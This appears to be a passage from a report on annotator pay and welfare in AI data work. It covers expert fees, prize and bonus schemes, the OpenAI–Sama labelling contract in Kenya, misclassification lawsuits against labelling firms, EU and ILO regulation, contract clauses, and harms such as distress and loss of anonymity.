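*KoBLEX* (2025), a set of Korean legal questions, paid its legal experts a flat 100,000 won (about $75) each to revise 20 items and evaluate 60 more. The researchers estimated that this would take 2.5 hours, which gives 40,000 won an hour, about four times the Korean minimum wage. But 2.5 hours leaves less than two minutes per item. At four minutes an item, the experts would have earned about 19,000 won an hour. A flat fee for experts should therefore be based on a timed pilot, just like a piece rate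 for crowdworkers.

### Market rates in 2026

AI companies now set the highest rates in the market. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that listings on Mercor ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, and that the company claimed an average of $86 on its website. In February, the Advisor Perspectives column *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) put the number of people Mercor pays by the hour at around 30,000. By October, recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to condensed matter physicists and up to $120 to software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) gives Mercor's average for that month as $110.

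Most of these figures are advertised rates, and companies advertise high rates to attract recruits. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide for applicants, puts the national average for all AI trainers at $31 an hour in early 2026. In early December, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work, according to AITraining.jobs.

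A high hourly rate doesn't guarantee a high income, because there may be few hours of work. Fortune reported that Mercor paid out about $2 million a day. At $86 an hour, that pays for about 23,000 hours of work a day, or less than one hour for each of its 30,000 people. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different weeks, but it suggests that many of them had little or no work. Built In describes typical Mercor projects as 10 to 30 hours a week for three to four weeks, after which the expert has to find another.

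A university team can seldom match these rates for long, and the rates are a doubtful guide to fairness. They reward skills that a few rich buyers currently need, and they can fall suddenly. They also undervalue some expertise, as the $10 listing for bilingual experts shows. The politeness team could not do its work without someone who knows both Nigerian English and linguistics, but the market pays far more for knowledge of private equity.

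### University pay scales

Academic projects often hire students, and then the university's pay scale sets the rate. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) studied how 142 publications had used 36 datasets. The first author and two research assistants did the annotation over several months, searching papers, appendices and code for details of how each dataset had been used. Following university guidelines, the assistants earned €12 an hour without a degree or €14 with a bachelor's. Germany's minimum wage was €12 from October 2022 to the end of 2023, so if the work fell in that period, the lower rate was the legal minimum.

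With a pay scale, students don't have to bargain with their own professors, and hourly employment normally includes pay for training and meetings. But the scale bases pay on degrees rather than tasks, so an assistant who reconstructs a dataset's history from someone else's code earns the same as one who makes photocopies.

Some teams pay more than the scale. In *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), a study of how annotators mark up narratives in text, student assistants earned €13.52 or €15.21 an hour during the pilot. For the main study, four more students received €912.60 each for an estimated 50 hours, or about €18.25 an hour. The same sum would pay for exactly 60 hours at €15.21, so the extra pay disappears if the work takes that long. Under an hourly contract, the university would have paid the students for any hours beyond the estimate.

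*MRMR* (2025), a test of searching text and images, paid annotators $7 an hour, which its researchers describe as competitive with teaching assistants' pay at the annotators' universities. The researchers also recommended a limit of ten questions a day. Teaching pay is a sensible estimate of lost earnings for students who could be teaching instead, but if a university underpays its teaching assistants, matching their pay underpays the annotators too. Rates for postgraduates vary widely. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) paid three NLP postgraduates $30 an hour plus performance bonuses. Its crowdworkers, who had to pass an English test and could lose their pay for failing hidden attention checks, earned more than $7.25 an hour.

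### Co-authorship and donated time

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions written by nearly 1,000 people, most of them professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, list the chance to become a co-author of the paper, open to anyone with an accepted question, as part of the incentive alongside cash prizes. In its call for entries, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, the Center for AI Safety promised that contributors with more accepted questions would appear higher in the author list.

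Co-authorship is worth much less to a practising nurse or lawyer than to someone whose career depends on publications. It also loses value as the author list grows, because a hiring committee learns little from one name among a thousand. The journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), appeared in *Nature* with a byline of two organisations and a "contributors consortium", which makes each contributor's promised place in the author order less visible.

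Authorship also differs from wages because it gives credit for an intellectual contribution, while wages compensate people for their time. Simson and colleagues paid their research assistants but did not make them authors, whereas most people who wrote questions for Humanity's Last Exam became authors but were not paid. Someone who shapes the annotation scheme and spends 40 hours applying it has a good claim to both authorship and pay.

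Offering authorship as the only payment is most worrying when the annotator is a student. A doctoral student whose supervisor controls the funding and writes the references cannot easily turn down a request to label 1,000 sentences over the weekend. The work then appears in the paper as annotation by the authors, at no cost. Using authors as annotators also carries a scientific risk, because an author who knows which result would support the paper may lean towards it in unclear cases. Kwok and colleagues avoided this by using only annotators who were not authors.

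Employers sometimes donate their experts' time. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares two ways of judging the quality of legal work, some lawyers took part through their firms' pro bono programmes without extra pay. Others came through the labelling company Snorkel AI, which typically paid them $100 to $150 an hour. The pro bono lawyers presumably kept their salaries, so their firms bore most of the cost of their time. But pro bono hours usually go to clients who cannot afford a lawyer, so it is fair to ask whether a benchmark should take up those hours.

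### Prizes

Humanity's Last Exam had a $500,000 prize pool, sponsored by Scale AI. The organisers awarded $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. A question first had to stump several leading language models. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 stumped the models and went to human reviewers.

The prize money averages about $38 for each of those 13,000 questions. If a question took three hours to write and justify, which is a guess, the average pay was about $13 an hour, less than the politeness team pays its crowdworkers. But about 96% of the questions that reached reviewers won nothing, and 50 questions won half the money. One of the top contributors reports, on a personal website also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, having 14 questions accepted and winning $500 in total.

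Prizes reward the few best entries and favour people who can afford to risk working unpaid. The organisers' maximum cost was fixed from the start, however many people entered. The Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms* made the judges' decisions final and winners responsible for their own taxes. Scale AI's current contractors, some of whom presumably wrote questions for a living, were not eligible to win.

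In the organisers' defence, entry was voluntary and the rules were public. A prize also works well for a salaried professor who spends an evening on a clever question just for fun and a line on a CV. But it is a poor way to pay anyone who needs the money, because they will not know for months whether they have earned any.

### A bonus scheme in numbers

Many projects combine a guaranteed payment with a bonus for work that passes review. Rein and colleagues paid this way for GPQA (2023), a set of graduate-level science questions. Writers earned more when other experts agreed with their answers and when skilled non-experts got the questions wrong. The bonuses rewarded the correct and hard questions that the dataset needed.

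In this invented example, a project collects hard medical questions. A question passes if two other physicians independently reach the writer's answer and most non-physicians using a search engine do not. Each question takes an hour to write. Dr A's questions pass 80% of the time and Dr B's pass 30%. The table compares four pay rules that each give Dr A about $100 an hour.

| Pay rule | Dr A's expected hourly pay | Dr B's expected hourly pay | Cost of a usable question from A | Cost of a usable question from B |
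|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 an hour | $100 | $100 | $125 | $333 |
| $70 a question, plus $40 if it passes | $102 | $82 | $128 | $273 |
| $30 a question, plus $90 if it passes | $102 | $57 | $128 | $190 |
| $125 if it passes, otherwise nothing | $100 | $37.50 | $125 | $125 |

With hourly pay, the requester bears the cost of failed questions and pays $333 for each usable one from Dr B. Under the last rule, the requester pays $125 for each usable question, whoever wrote it, and the physicians bear the cost of the failures, so Dr B earns $37.50 an hour.

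Dr A takes on some risk too. Over ten questions, Dr A has a 12% chance that six or fewer will pass, which would mean earning at most $750 for ten hours instead of the expected $1,000. Dr B has a 38% chance of earning $250 or less.

The requester has a reasonable argument for bonuses. Dr B may be careless, and nobody can tell before the work starts. A bonus encourages Dr B to take more care or to leave. Ho and colleagues found in experiments that bonuses improve work when effort makes a difference, as it surely does in writing hard questions.

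But a question can also fail because of the reviewers. If a physician answers a good question correctly 85% of the time, two physicians working independently will both do so only 72% of the time, and a writer whose questions are all good loses the bonus on 28% of them. Reviewers do much worse on some tasks. In the study by Kwok and colleagues, the annotators disagreed on 73 of 120 pairs of answers, and they did little better than chance at picking the false one, mainly because the passage they had to judge by often lacked the relevant fact. If they had been paid for correct answers, their pay would have depended mostly on luck.

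A pass mark makes pay depend more on luck. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024), human experts took quizzes of 20 to 40 questions about recent scientific papers, as a baseline for software. They received a base payment per question, and those who scored 80% or more received the same amount again for each correct answer. On a 20-question quiz, 16 correct answers would pay 36 times the base amount, while 15 would pay 20 times under that rule alone. Someone with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would reach the pass mark on that quiz only 63% of the time.

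Requesters can keep the incentive and still carry most of the risk. The second rule in the table does this by guaranteeing $70 an hour. *MRMR* adjusted pay for quality by only about 10%, or 70 cents an hour. Paying the bonus when the reviewers were at fault also helps, as does paying for time spent on revisions.

### Unequal pay for experts

*SafeTutors* (2026), a test of whether AI tutors teach safely, paid three groups of annotators at different rates. Three doctoral students earned $15 an hour and were also paid for the sessions in which they practised applying the criteria consistently. Twenty-four crowdworkers on Prolific earned $10, and six undergraduates in mathematics, physics and chemistry from nationally ranked technical universities earned $5. The researchers note that $5 was above the local minimum wage everywhere they recruited. Still, the undergraduates were hired for their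 subject knowledge and earned half as much as the crowdworkers, probably because Prolific has a minimum rate and direct recruitment of students has none.

Paying experts more than other annotators is easier to defend when they do work that others cannot than when everybody does the same task. *LexPilot* (2026), a test of how well AI handles questions from people seeking legal advice in China, had eight law students and eight students from other fields each write 50 requests for advice, and paid them all $7 an hour. Two experts with master's degrees in law earned $15 for other tasks, including a review of all 800 requests.

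Pay for legal experts varies widely between projects. *DLawBench* (2026), which tests AI on legal consultations with several rounds of questions, paid its experts up to about four times as much as *LexPilot* did.

| Project | Who did the work | Approximate hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| *LexPilot* | Experts with master's degrees in law | $15 |
| *KoBLEX* | Korean legal experts | $30, if the time estimate is right |
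| *DLawBench* | Legal experts checking results | $40–60 |
| *JudgmentBench* | Lawyers hired through Snorkel AI | $100–150 |
| *JudgmentBench* | Lawyers working through their firms | No extra pay |

The table shows that "we paid experts a competitive rate" could describe very different rates. It does not prove that anyone was underpaid, because the tasks, the lawyers' experience and the countries they work in all differ.

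Location accounts for some of the largest gaps in expert pay. The physicians on *BanTMedQA* averaged $3 to $4 an hour, and Mercor's rate for primary care physicians is about 40 times that. For a Bangladeshi research group hiring Bangladeshi doctors, the national pay scale is a sensible standard, just as local rates are for crowdworkers who live near the requester. It is a weaker guide for a rich company buying the same answers for a commercial product, because the work requires both medicine and Bangla, and few American physicians could do it at any price.

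Trial tasks can lower an expert's real pay further. *DLawBench* chose annotators partly by the quality of a pilot task. This is a good way to find out who can do the work, but either the applicants or the requester must bear the cost. Suppose ten lawyers each spend two hours on an unpaid trial, and two of them are then hired for ten hours each at $100 an hour. Together the ten lawyers work 40 hours for $2,000, or $50 an hour. Paying for the trials at the same rate would cost another $2,000, as much as the job itself. Half-hour trials would cost only $500, so a requester who pays for trials has a reason to keep them short.

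The politeness team's two linguists, one American and one Nigerian, have salaries equivalent to $50 and $4 an hour (both figures are invented). If the team paid for lost earnings, the Nigerian linguist would get about a quarter of the crowdworkers' rate, despite having helped write the guidelines the crowdworkers apply. The team decides to pay both linguists $50 an hour. The full 80 hours would cost $4,000, more than the rest of the project, so the team halves the number of messages to 300 each and spends $2,000. Both linguists will also be listed as authors because they designed the annotation scheme. Before promising any money, the team asks each university whether its staff may accept extra pay from a research grant.

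## Hiring annotators through a labelling company

The politeness team recruits its own annotators and linguists, so it knows what each of them earns. A client that hires a labelling company knows only what it pays the company. Many AI developers accept this because they don't want to find, train and pay thousands of people in a dozen countries themselves.

### Where the client's money goes

Several firms can stand between a developer and an annotator. Scale AI, which supplies labelled data to leading AI developers, has recruited people through its own platforms, Outlier and Remotasks, and through a staffing firm called HireArt. Each firm in the chain has to cover its costs from the client's payment, and most also take a profit.

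Suppose a developer pays $20 for an hour of labelling (the figures are invented). The labelling company keeps 40% and passes $12 to a local subcontractor, which keeps half and pays the annotator $6. If the annotator also does 18 minutes of unpaid work for every paid hour, she earns $4.62 per hour worked. A second developer receives an identical invoice from a company that also keeps 40% but employs its annotators directly and pays them for all their time, so they earn $12 an hour.

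Many clients agree a price per item instead, and then they do not even know how many hours of work they are buying.

### OpenAI and Sama

In late 2021 OpenAI was building a program to detect violence, hate speech and sexual abuse in text, which it would use to filter its chatbot's answers and clean the data for later models. The program needed examples that people had labelled, so OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco company that employs people in Kenya, Uganda and India and markets itself as an "ethical AI" firm. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported on the arrangement for TIME magazine using interviews with four of the workers and hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips.

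OpenAI and Sama signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total, and OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Around three dozen people in Nairobi worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

| Who received the money | Hourly amount | Share of OpenAI's $12.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior annotator, after tax | $1.32 | 11% |
| Junior annotator who exceeded every target, after tax | $1.44 | 12% |
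| Senior annotator who checked others' work and met every target, after tax | up to $2 | 16% |
| All staff on the project, after tax, according to Sama | $1.46–3.74 | 12–30% |

Junior annotators had a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, plus about $70 a month because the texts were so explicit. This allowance was nearly 30% of their guaranteed pay. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. Minimum wages normally apply before tax, so the gap between that figure and the after-tax wage of $1.32 is smaller than it looks.

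Sama's spokesperson said that the $12.50 covered all the project's costs, including infrastructure, salaries, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. That is a fair point, because an hour of labelling costs a company more than the annotator's wage. But the wage was such a small share of the price that a raise would have cost the client little. Doubling a junior annotator's pay of $1.44 would have added about 12% to the $12.50, before any extra tax. OpenAI told TIME that the contracts came to about $150,000 in the end, which is 12,000 hours at $12.50 an hour. Doubling the junior rate for all those hours would have cost about $17,000.

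Three workers said that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. An annotator has about two minutes for each passage at 250 a shift and nearly eight at 70. The workload also affected pay, part of which depended on speed and accuracy. All four workers said that the texts had scarred them and that the counselling did not help, while Sama said that licensed therapists were available at any time.

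OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. OpenAI also said it had understood that workers could opt out without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit content. Even if all of this is true, a client that sets neither a wage nor a workload leaves both to a supplier with a reason to keep its costs down.

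Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. It had begun a separate pilot collecting images for OpenAI, and said it pulled out after OpenAI sent instructions that mentioned illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images. Four employees remembered their managers instead attributing the decision to a TIME investigation of Sama's work for Facebook, in which moderators reviewed violent videos for as little as $1.50 an hour. Three days after TIME published the investigation, Sama's chief executive told senior staff that the company would wind down the OpenAI work.

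Whichever reason mattered more, the annotators ended up worse off. Most moved to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work was "a way to provide for our families". In January 2023 Sama announced that it would leave language and moderation work and give up a $3.9 million contract with Facebook, which eliminated about 200 jobs in Nairobi. The publicity ended the badly paid work but did not raise anyone's wage.

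### What followed in Kenya

Four people who had worked on the OpenAI project petitioned Kenya's parliament in July 2023 to investigate their conditions. In the main court cases, Sama's Facebook moderators sued both Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta. Meta argued that it had never employed them and that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the cases could go ahead in Kenya, but it did not decide whether Meta owed the workers anything.

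Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, reports that the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing in November 2026. The group objects that workers have to pursue a contractor and cannot reach the company that benefits from their work. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports that thirty former moderators are claiming 3.6 billion shillings from Meta and Sama's Kenyan company. That is 120 million shillings each, or roughly $900,000. The sum is many times what any of them could have earned at Sama because the claim covers psychological harm and exploitation as well as pay.

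The workers have also organised. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) follows moderators for Meta, TikTok and ChatGPT as they press the companies over the human cost of the work. Some of them founded the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. *Data Workers Organizing*, a documentary by Mathenge, a former team leader on the OpenAI project, traces the union to conditions at Sama.

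A newer group, the Data Labelers Association, is campaigning for better pay, benefits and mental health services, and against restrictive non-disclosure agreements. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, describes its members as part of a workforce that often earns a few dollars a day. These agreements affect pay as well as free speech, because annotators who may not discuss a project cannot easily compare rates.

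*Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026), an opinion piece about a separate case against Meta, argues that Kenya's government has in effect taken the company's side because it wants outsourcing jobs.

### Employees and contractors

Sama's annotators were employees with a monthly salary, so employment law covered them, but they still took home less than $2 an hour. Employment guarantees only the legal minimum where someone works. Many annotators, and nearly all crowdworkers, lack even that because the companies that pay them classify them as independent contractors.

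The distinction between employees and contractors is old and makes sense for many jobs. A plumber who sets her own prices and works for forty households a month is running a business. An annotator who logs in to one platform, works at its rates and follows its instructions looks much more like an employee. Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* says that employees in California get the minimum wage, overtime, meal and rest breaks, payment on time, reimbursement for business expenses and accurate payroll records, and that contractors do not. The firm is suing two labelling companies, so it has a stake in the argument, but the list is uncontroversial.

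California starts from the presumption that a worker is an employee. To rebut it, a company has to prove all three parts of the state's ABC test:

- (A) The worker is free from the company's control, both in the contract and in practice.
- (B) The work is outside the company's usual business.
- (C) The worker has an independent business or trade of the same kind.

Part B of California's test is especially hard for a labelling company to pass, because labelling is its usual business. The company might do better on part C with a radiologist who has her own practice and reviews scans for several clients, but passing one part is not enough. US federal law uses a looser test that weighs several factors together, so the same annotator could be an employee under California law and a contractor under federal law.

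### The American lawsuits

Steve McKinney, a former Scale AI worker, sued the company in San Francisco in December 2024. According to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), McKinney alleged that Scale promised recruits $25 to $40 an hour and flexible hours, then used algorithms to reduce their pay. According to the law firm King & Siegel's account of the case, *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, the company also allegedly took regular screenshots of workers' computers, docked their pay when a task took longer than estimated, and moved them to lower-paying projects without notice.

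A time limit like that can leave an annotator earning less than minimum wage, even at a generous hourly rate. If Scale promised her $30 an hour but allowed 20 minutes for a task that took 40, she would receive $10 for 40 minutes of work, or $15 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage of $16.90. Unpaid training, which Clarkson's clients also describe, would lower the figure further. Employees can have similar problems. Gazetteer SF reported on another suit against Scale, in which a woman who says she was a full-time employee alleges that the company's tracking software left out meetings and phone calls and that pay stopped when a task's allotted time ran out.

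Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and the court has given the settlement preliminary approval. It covers everyone who lived in California and worked as a contributor for Scale, for a company called Smart Ecosystem or through HireArt between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026. King & Siegel put the number in the thousands. If there were 10,000 (a guess), each would get $1,250 before lawyers' fees. Meta's investment valued Scale at $29 billion in 2025, and the settlement is about 0.04% of that. Because the parties settled, the court did not decide whether Scale's workers were employees, and other labelling companies can still argue that theirs are not. The US Department of Labor dropped its own investigation of Scale in May 2025.

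Scale's competitors face the same question. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) covers a proposed class action in California, in which a worker alleges that Surge AI deliberately classified its annotators as contractors to save on labour costs. Koo (2026), in *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*, reports a federal suit in Texas on behalf of more than 30,000 people who worked through Mercor. Neither case has a reported ruling on the workers' status.

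Mercor began by asking the judge to send the Texas case to arbitration, Morse (2026) reported in June in *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*. Arbitration is a private procedure that companies often require in their contracts, and workers usually have to bring their claims separately. Someone who has lost $400 in unpaid training time is unlikely to hire a lawyer for that claim alone, so the choice between court and arbitration can decide whether most workers ever claim anything. Mercor also faces at least seven class actions over a breach of contractors' personal data, Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal.

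Public authorities that sue can win employee status for workers as well as money. Law360's *Staffing App Will Pay $2.3M, Treat Drivers As Employees* describes the October 2026 settlement of a suit that the city of San Francisco brought against a gig staffing company outside the labelling industry. The payment is less than a fifth of Scale's, but the company will also treat all its California workers as employees, which gives them minimum wage and overtime rights from now on.

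### Europe and the International Labour Organization

Member states of the European Union had until December 2, 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive applies to work done in the EU through a digital labour platform, including work done entirely online, wherever the platform is based. If the facts show that a platform controls and directs someone's work, national law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. People who work through a subcontractor must have the same protection as those who deal with the platform directly. A platform must also explain the automated systems it uses to monitor and manage people, and a person must make any decision to suspend or close an account.

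This should help an annotator in Berlin who works for an American platform, though the directive sets no wage and each country decides which facts count as control. Where a government has missed the deadline, workers generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. The directive does not cover an annotator in Nairobi or Lagos, even when the client is in Paris.

In June 2025, the member states, employers and unions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, decided that new global rules on platform work should take the form of a binding convention with a non-binding recommendation. They scheduled the second and final round of negotiations for June 2026. An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and many take years to do so or never do. Annotators outside Europe and California will therefore depend for some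 time on the terms that clients and labelling companies agree.

### Writing pay into the contract

A client has its greatest influence before it signs. It can ask the labelling company what the annotators will take home for each hour of work, and treat a refusal to answer as a reason to go elsewhere. Denton and colleagues give similar advice on crowdsourcing platforms, suggesting that requesters compare the platforms' minimum pay rules and support those that uphold fair pay. The answer then needs to go into the contract, along with the terms that keep it from losing its value:

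| Clause | What to require | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Wage floor | A minimum hourly amount, stated after tax and company deductions | Compare payslips with recorded hours |
| Paid time | Pay for training, screening tests, meetings and corrections | Ask annotators what they do off the clock |
| Overruns | No cut in pay when a task takes longer than its estimate | Look for tasks with more recorded time than paid time |
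| Payment dates | Payment within two weeks, including for work the client rejects | Payment records |
| Complaints | A contact outside the labelling company, a deadline for replies and no retaliation | Review complaints and their outcomes |
| Subcontractors | The same terms at every firm in the chain | A current list of firms and their headcounts |
| Early ending | Notice pay if either side cancels | Final payslips |

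Most of these clauses address problems seen in the cases. A promise of $25 an hour is worth little if pay stops after 20 minutes, and Sama's annotators lost their bonus when two companies they had no say in fell out. The complaints clause deserves more thought than it usually gets, because if 500 annotators make no complaints in a year, they most likely don't know where to complain or are afraid to.

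A simple audit can compare payslips with the labelling software's records and interviews with annotators. Suppose the wage floor is $15 an hour and a payslip shows $375 for 25 hours, which looks right. If the software recorded 31 hours of work and the annotator mentions two more hours of unpaid training, she earned only $11.36 an hour and the company owes her another $120. Interviews need to be confidential and away from managers. All four Sama workers who spoke to TIME did so anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods, and what they said about quotas differed from the company's account by a factor of two or more.

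A client that sets a wage floor also has to pay a higher price, or the labelling company may recover the money through higher quotas or less support for annotators. In an invented example, the politeness team asks a labelling company in Lagos for a quote. The company offers to do the 150 hours of rating for $18 an hour, or $2,700, about $900 less than the team's own budget. When asked, the company says annotators would get $2.50 an hour. Raising that to the team's rate of $15 adds $1,875, for a total of $4,575, close to what the team would spend on a crowdsourcing platform with high fees.

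The team continues to recruit annotators itself, though by then price has little to do with the decision. It wants to ask annotators about their first languages directly, and it remembers Friedman's Rwanda tribunal project, which could not describe its transcribers. A client that uses a labelling company can avoid that problem by adding a contract clause that requires the company to collect agreed demographic details, with the annotators' consent, and share the group totals.

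### Voluntary standards

The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profit groups, has published the best-known guidelines for clients on data enrichment, its term for labelling and similar work. It asks developers to pay everyone above the local living wage, run a pilot before the main project, choose suitable workers, give them tested instructions and keep in regular contact with them. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind tried the guidelines in its own projects and published an account with the Partnership in 2022.

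An auditor can check a payslip against the living wage requirement, but members do not have to prove that they follow it. OpenAI belonged to the Partnership when TIME revealed what Sama's annotators earned.

Developers' own standards tend to be vaguer. Facebook told TIME that it requires its outsourcing partners to "provide industry-leading pay, benefits and support", at a time when some of Sama's moderators earned $1.50 an hour. In the system card for its Claude 4 models (2025), a public report on how it built and tested them, Anthropic commits to using only platforms that share its belief in fair and ethical compensation, and says its supplier agreement includes standards for workers' wellbeing. Neither company gave an hourly figure in these statements, so an annotator could not tell from them whether her pay fell short.

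Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford, rates labelling companies and platforms. It awards up to ten points, two each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. The first point in each category is for a basic standard and the second is for a more demanding one. For pay, these are roughly the local minimum wage and the local living wage. Fairwork gave Sama about half the points in 2023 and has given Scale AI's Remotasks no more than two in its ratings of online platforms.

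A client should check the pay points as well as the total, since a company could score five with good contracts and managers while paying less than a living wage. Fairwork awards a point only when it has evidence that the company meets the standard, so a low score can also mean that the company offered no proof. That rule is sensible for anyone deciding whom to hire, but it makes a low score weaker evidence of mistreatment.

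These efforts have given clients something specific to ask for, and Fairwork lists policies that companies changed after talking to its researchers. There is much less evidence of an effect on wages. In 2026, Koebler was still describing pay of a few dollars a day, more than three years after the Sama story and even longer after the Partnership's first guidance. Compliance is voluntary, and a labelling company that pays more has to explain its higher price to clients who may never check what annotators earn. So far, annotators have recovered money mostly through the courts.

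### The companies' case

Labelling companies can argue that their wages should be judged by local standards. By Sama's figures, its staff on the OpenAI project took home between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour, and even the lower figure is close to the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi. The comparison has some force, for the same reasons that favour local standards in general, but it depends on which local job one picks. One of the moderators in Hellerstein's report had taught science to university students before joining Sama, and a receptionist's wage is a low benchmark for someone with that background. The labelling work also involved reading descriptions of child abuse, which a receptionist's job does not.

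Sama also claims to have helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty. That is the company's own count, and estimating how many of them would have found other work would require a comparison with similar people Sama did not hire. Still, the workers who asked managers to keep the OpenAI project going clearly preferred it to the alternative. Critics who want clients to leave badly paying suppliers must account for the 200 people in Nairobi who lost their jobs when Sama left moderation. A client can avoid such job losses by staying and paying more, which would have been cheap on the OpenAI contract.

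Flexible hours are the best argument for contractor status, but that argument doesn't apply to annotators who work nine-hour shifts in an office. The survey by Moss and colleagues showed how much American crowdworkers value flexibility. Employment law doesn't stop a company from letting employees choose their hours, so a company could in principle offer both flexibility and a minimum wage. In practice, each employee brings fixed costs, such as payroll, tax records and training, so a company might not bother to hire someone who wants to label for three hours a month. Employment status would probably help people who work 30 hours a week on one platform and shut out some who work very little. A wage floor in the client's contract avoids this trade-off because it can apply to every hour worked, whatever the worker's legal status.

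## Protecting annotators from harms other than low pay

The politeness team can pay $15 an hour and still harm its annotators. For example, some of the marketplace messages may contain threats, and a careless data release could reveal an annotator's ratings to a former employer. Shmueli and colleagues wrote "Beyond Fair Pay" because most NLP researchers seemed to assume that a fair wage was enough to make crowdsourcing ethical. One course at Carnegie Mellon University taught students that paid labelling needed no ethics approval because it was not an experiment on human subjects.

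### Five harms that fair pay does not prevent

The most obvious harm is distress from disturbing content. Around 2000, people who annotated broadcast news for the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language datasets, reported intense irritation and nightmares about the work. People who label hate speech or descriptions of violence see far worse material. Some annotators have to provoke the harmful material themselves. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares content moderators, who review posts for online platforms, with red-teamers, who try to make AI models produce harmful output. A red-teamer thinks up a way past the model's safeguards, documents the output and starts again.

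Annotators can also reveal sensitive information about themselves. Someone who decides whether a tweet about immigration is hateful gives a hint of her politics, and someone who writes a story may draw on her own divorce. Shmueli and colleagues rate this risk as low for objective labels, medium for subjective labels and evaluation, and high for writing. The time a worker takes can also reveal personal information, such as a reading difficulty, and Mechanical Turk passed that time on to requesters automatically.

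US research rules require extra safeguards for vulnerable people, including children and those who are economically or educationally disadvantaged. On a crowdsourcing platform, a requester can rarely tell who is vulnerable. A 15-year-old could label sexual insults through a parent's account, and a worker who needs the income may keep labeling material that is making her ill.

Crowdworkers are less anonymous than requesters often think, because a platform gives each worker a permanent ID. On Mechanical Turk this was a string of 14 letters and digits, and Lease and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that Amazon used the same string for the worker's account on its other sites. Anyone could search for an ID online and find product reviews that might identify the worker. Some researchers made IDs public without knowing this, and a 2015 paper on translation ranked its workers by ID in a figure. Mechanical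 Turk's closure did not remove the IDs already in papers and datasets.

The last of the five harms is compulsive use of gamified tasks, which offer points or other rewards like a game. Graber and Graber argued in 2013 that these rewards release dopamine and could lead to addiction. Mechanical Turk added a dashboard where workers set daily targets for tasks and earnings. This harm is the most speculative of the five. Shmueli and colleagues cite no count of annotators who became addicted, and someone working toward a daily target may simply need the money.

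### Who counts as a human subject

Ethics review in the United States grew out of medical abuses. In the Tuskegee study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, researchers left 399 Black men with syphilis untreated to watch the disease progress. The Common Rule, which followed, binds federally funded research, and nearly all US universities apply it to their other research too. It doesn't cover most research inside companies, so a company can usually have people label violent texts without an ethics board's approval.

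A university project needs review if it is research with human subjects. Research means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, which covers most academic labelling projects. Under the Department of Health and Human Services' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), a human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher does either of two things:

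- (i) gets information by intervening or interacting with the person, and then uses, studies or analyses it;
- (ii) obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information.

Interaction includes any communication, so a team that posts a task and receives answers has interacted with its workers. The team also uses the answers, so whether (i) applies depends only on whether those answers are information *about* the workers.

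Benton, Coppersmith and Dredze (2017), in *Ethical Research Protocols for Social Media Health Research*, hold that labeling texts to train a model is not human-subjects research, because the researchers are not studying the annotators. If the researchers want to learn how people annotate, the annotators may be human subjects. Benton and colleagues advise anyone in doubt to ask their ethics board.

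Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, reach a similar conclusion by a longer argument. Information can come from a person without being about that person. Researchers often label data themselves, and nobody thinks they are experimenting on themselves. A crowdworker who does the same job is therefore acting as an extra member of the research team. If every exchange of useful information created a human subject, every member of every research team would be one, which is absurd.

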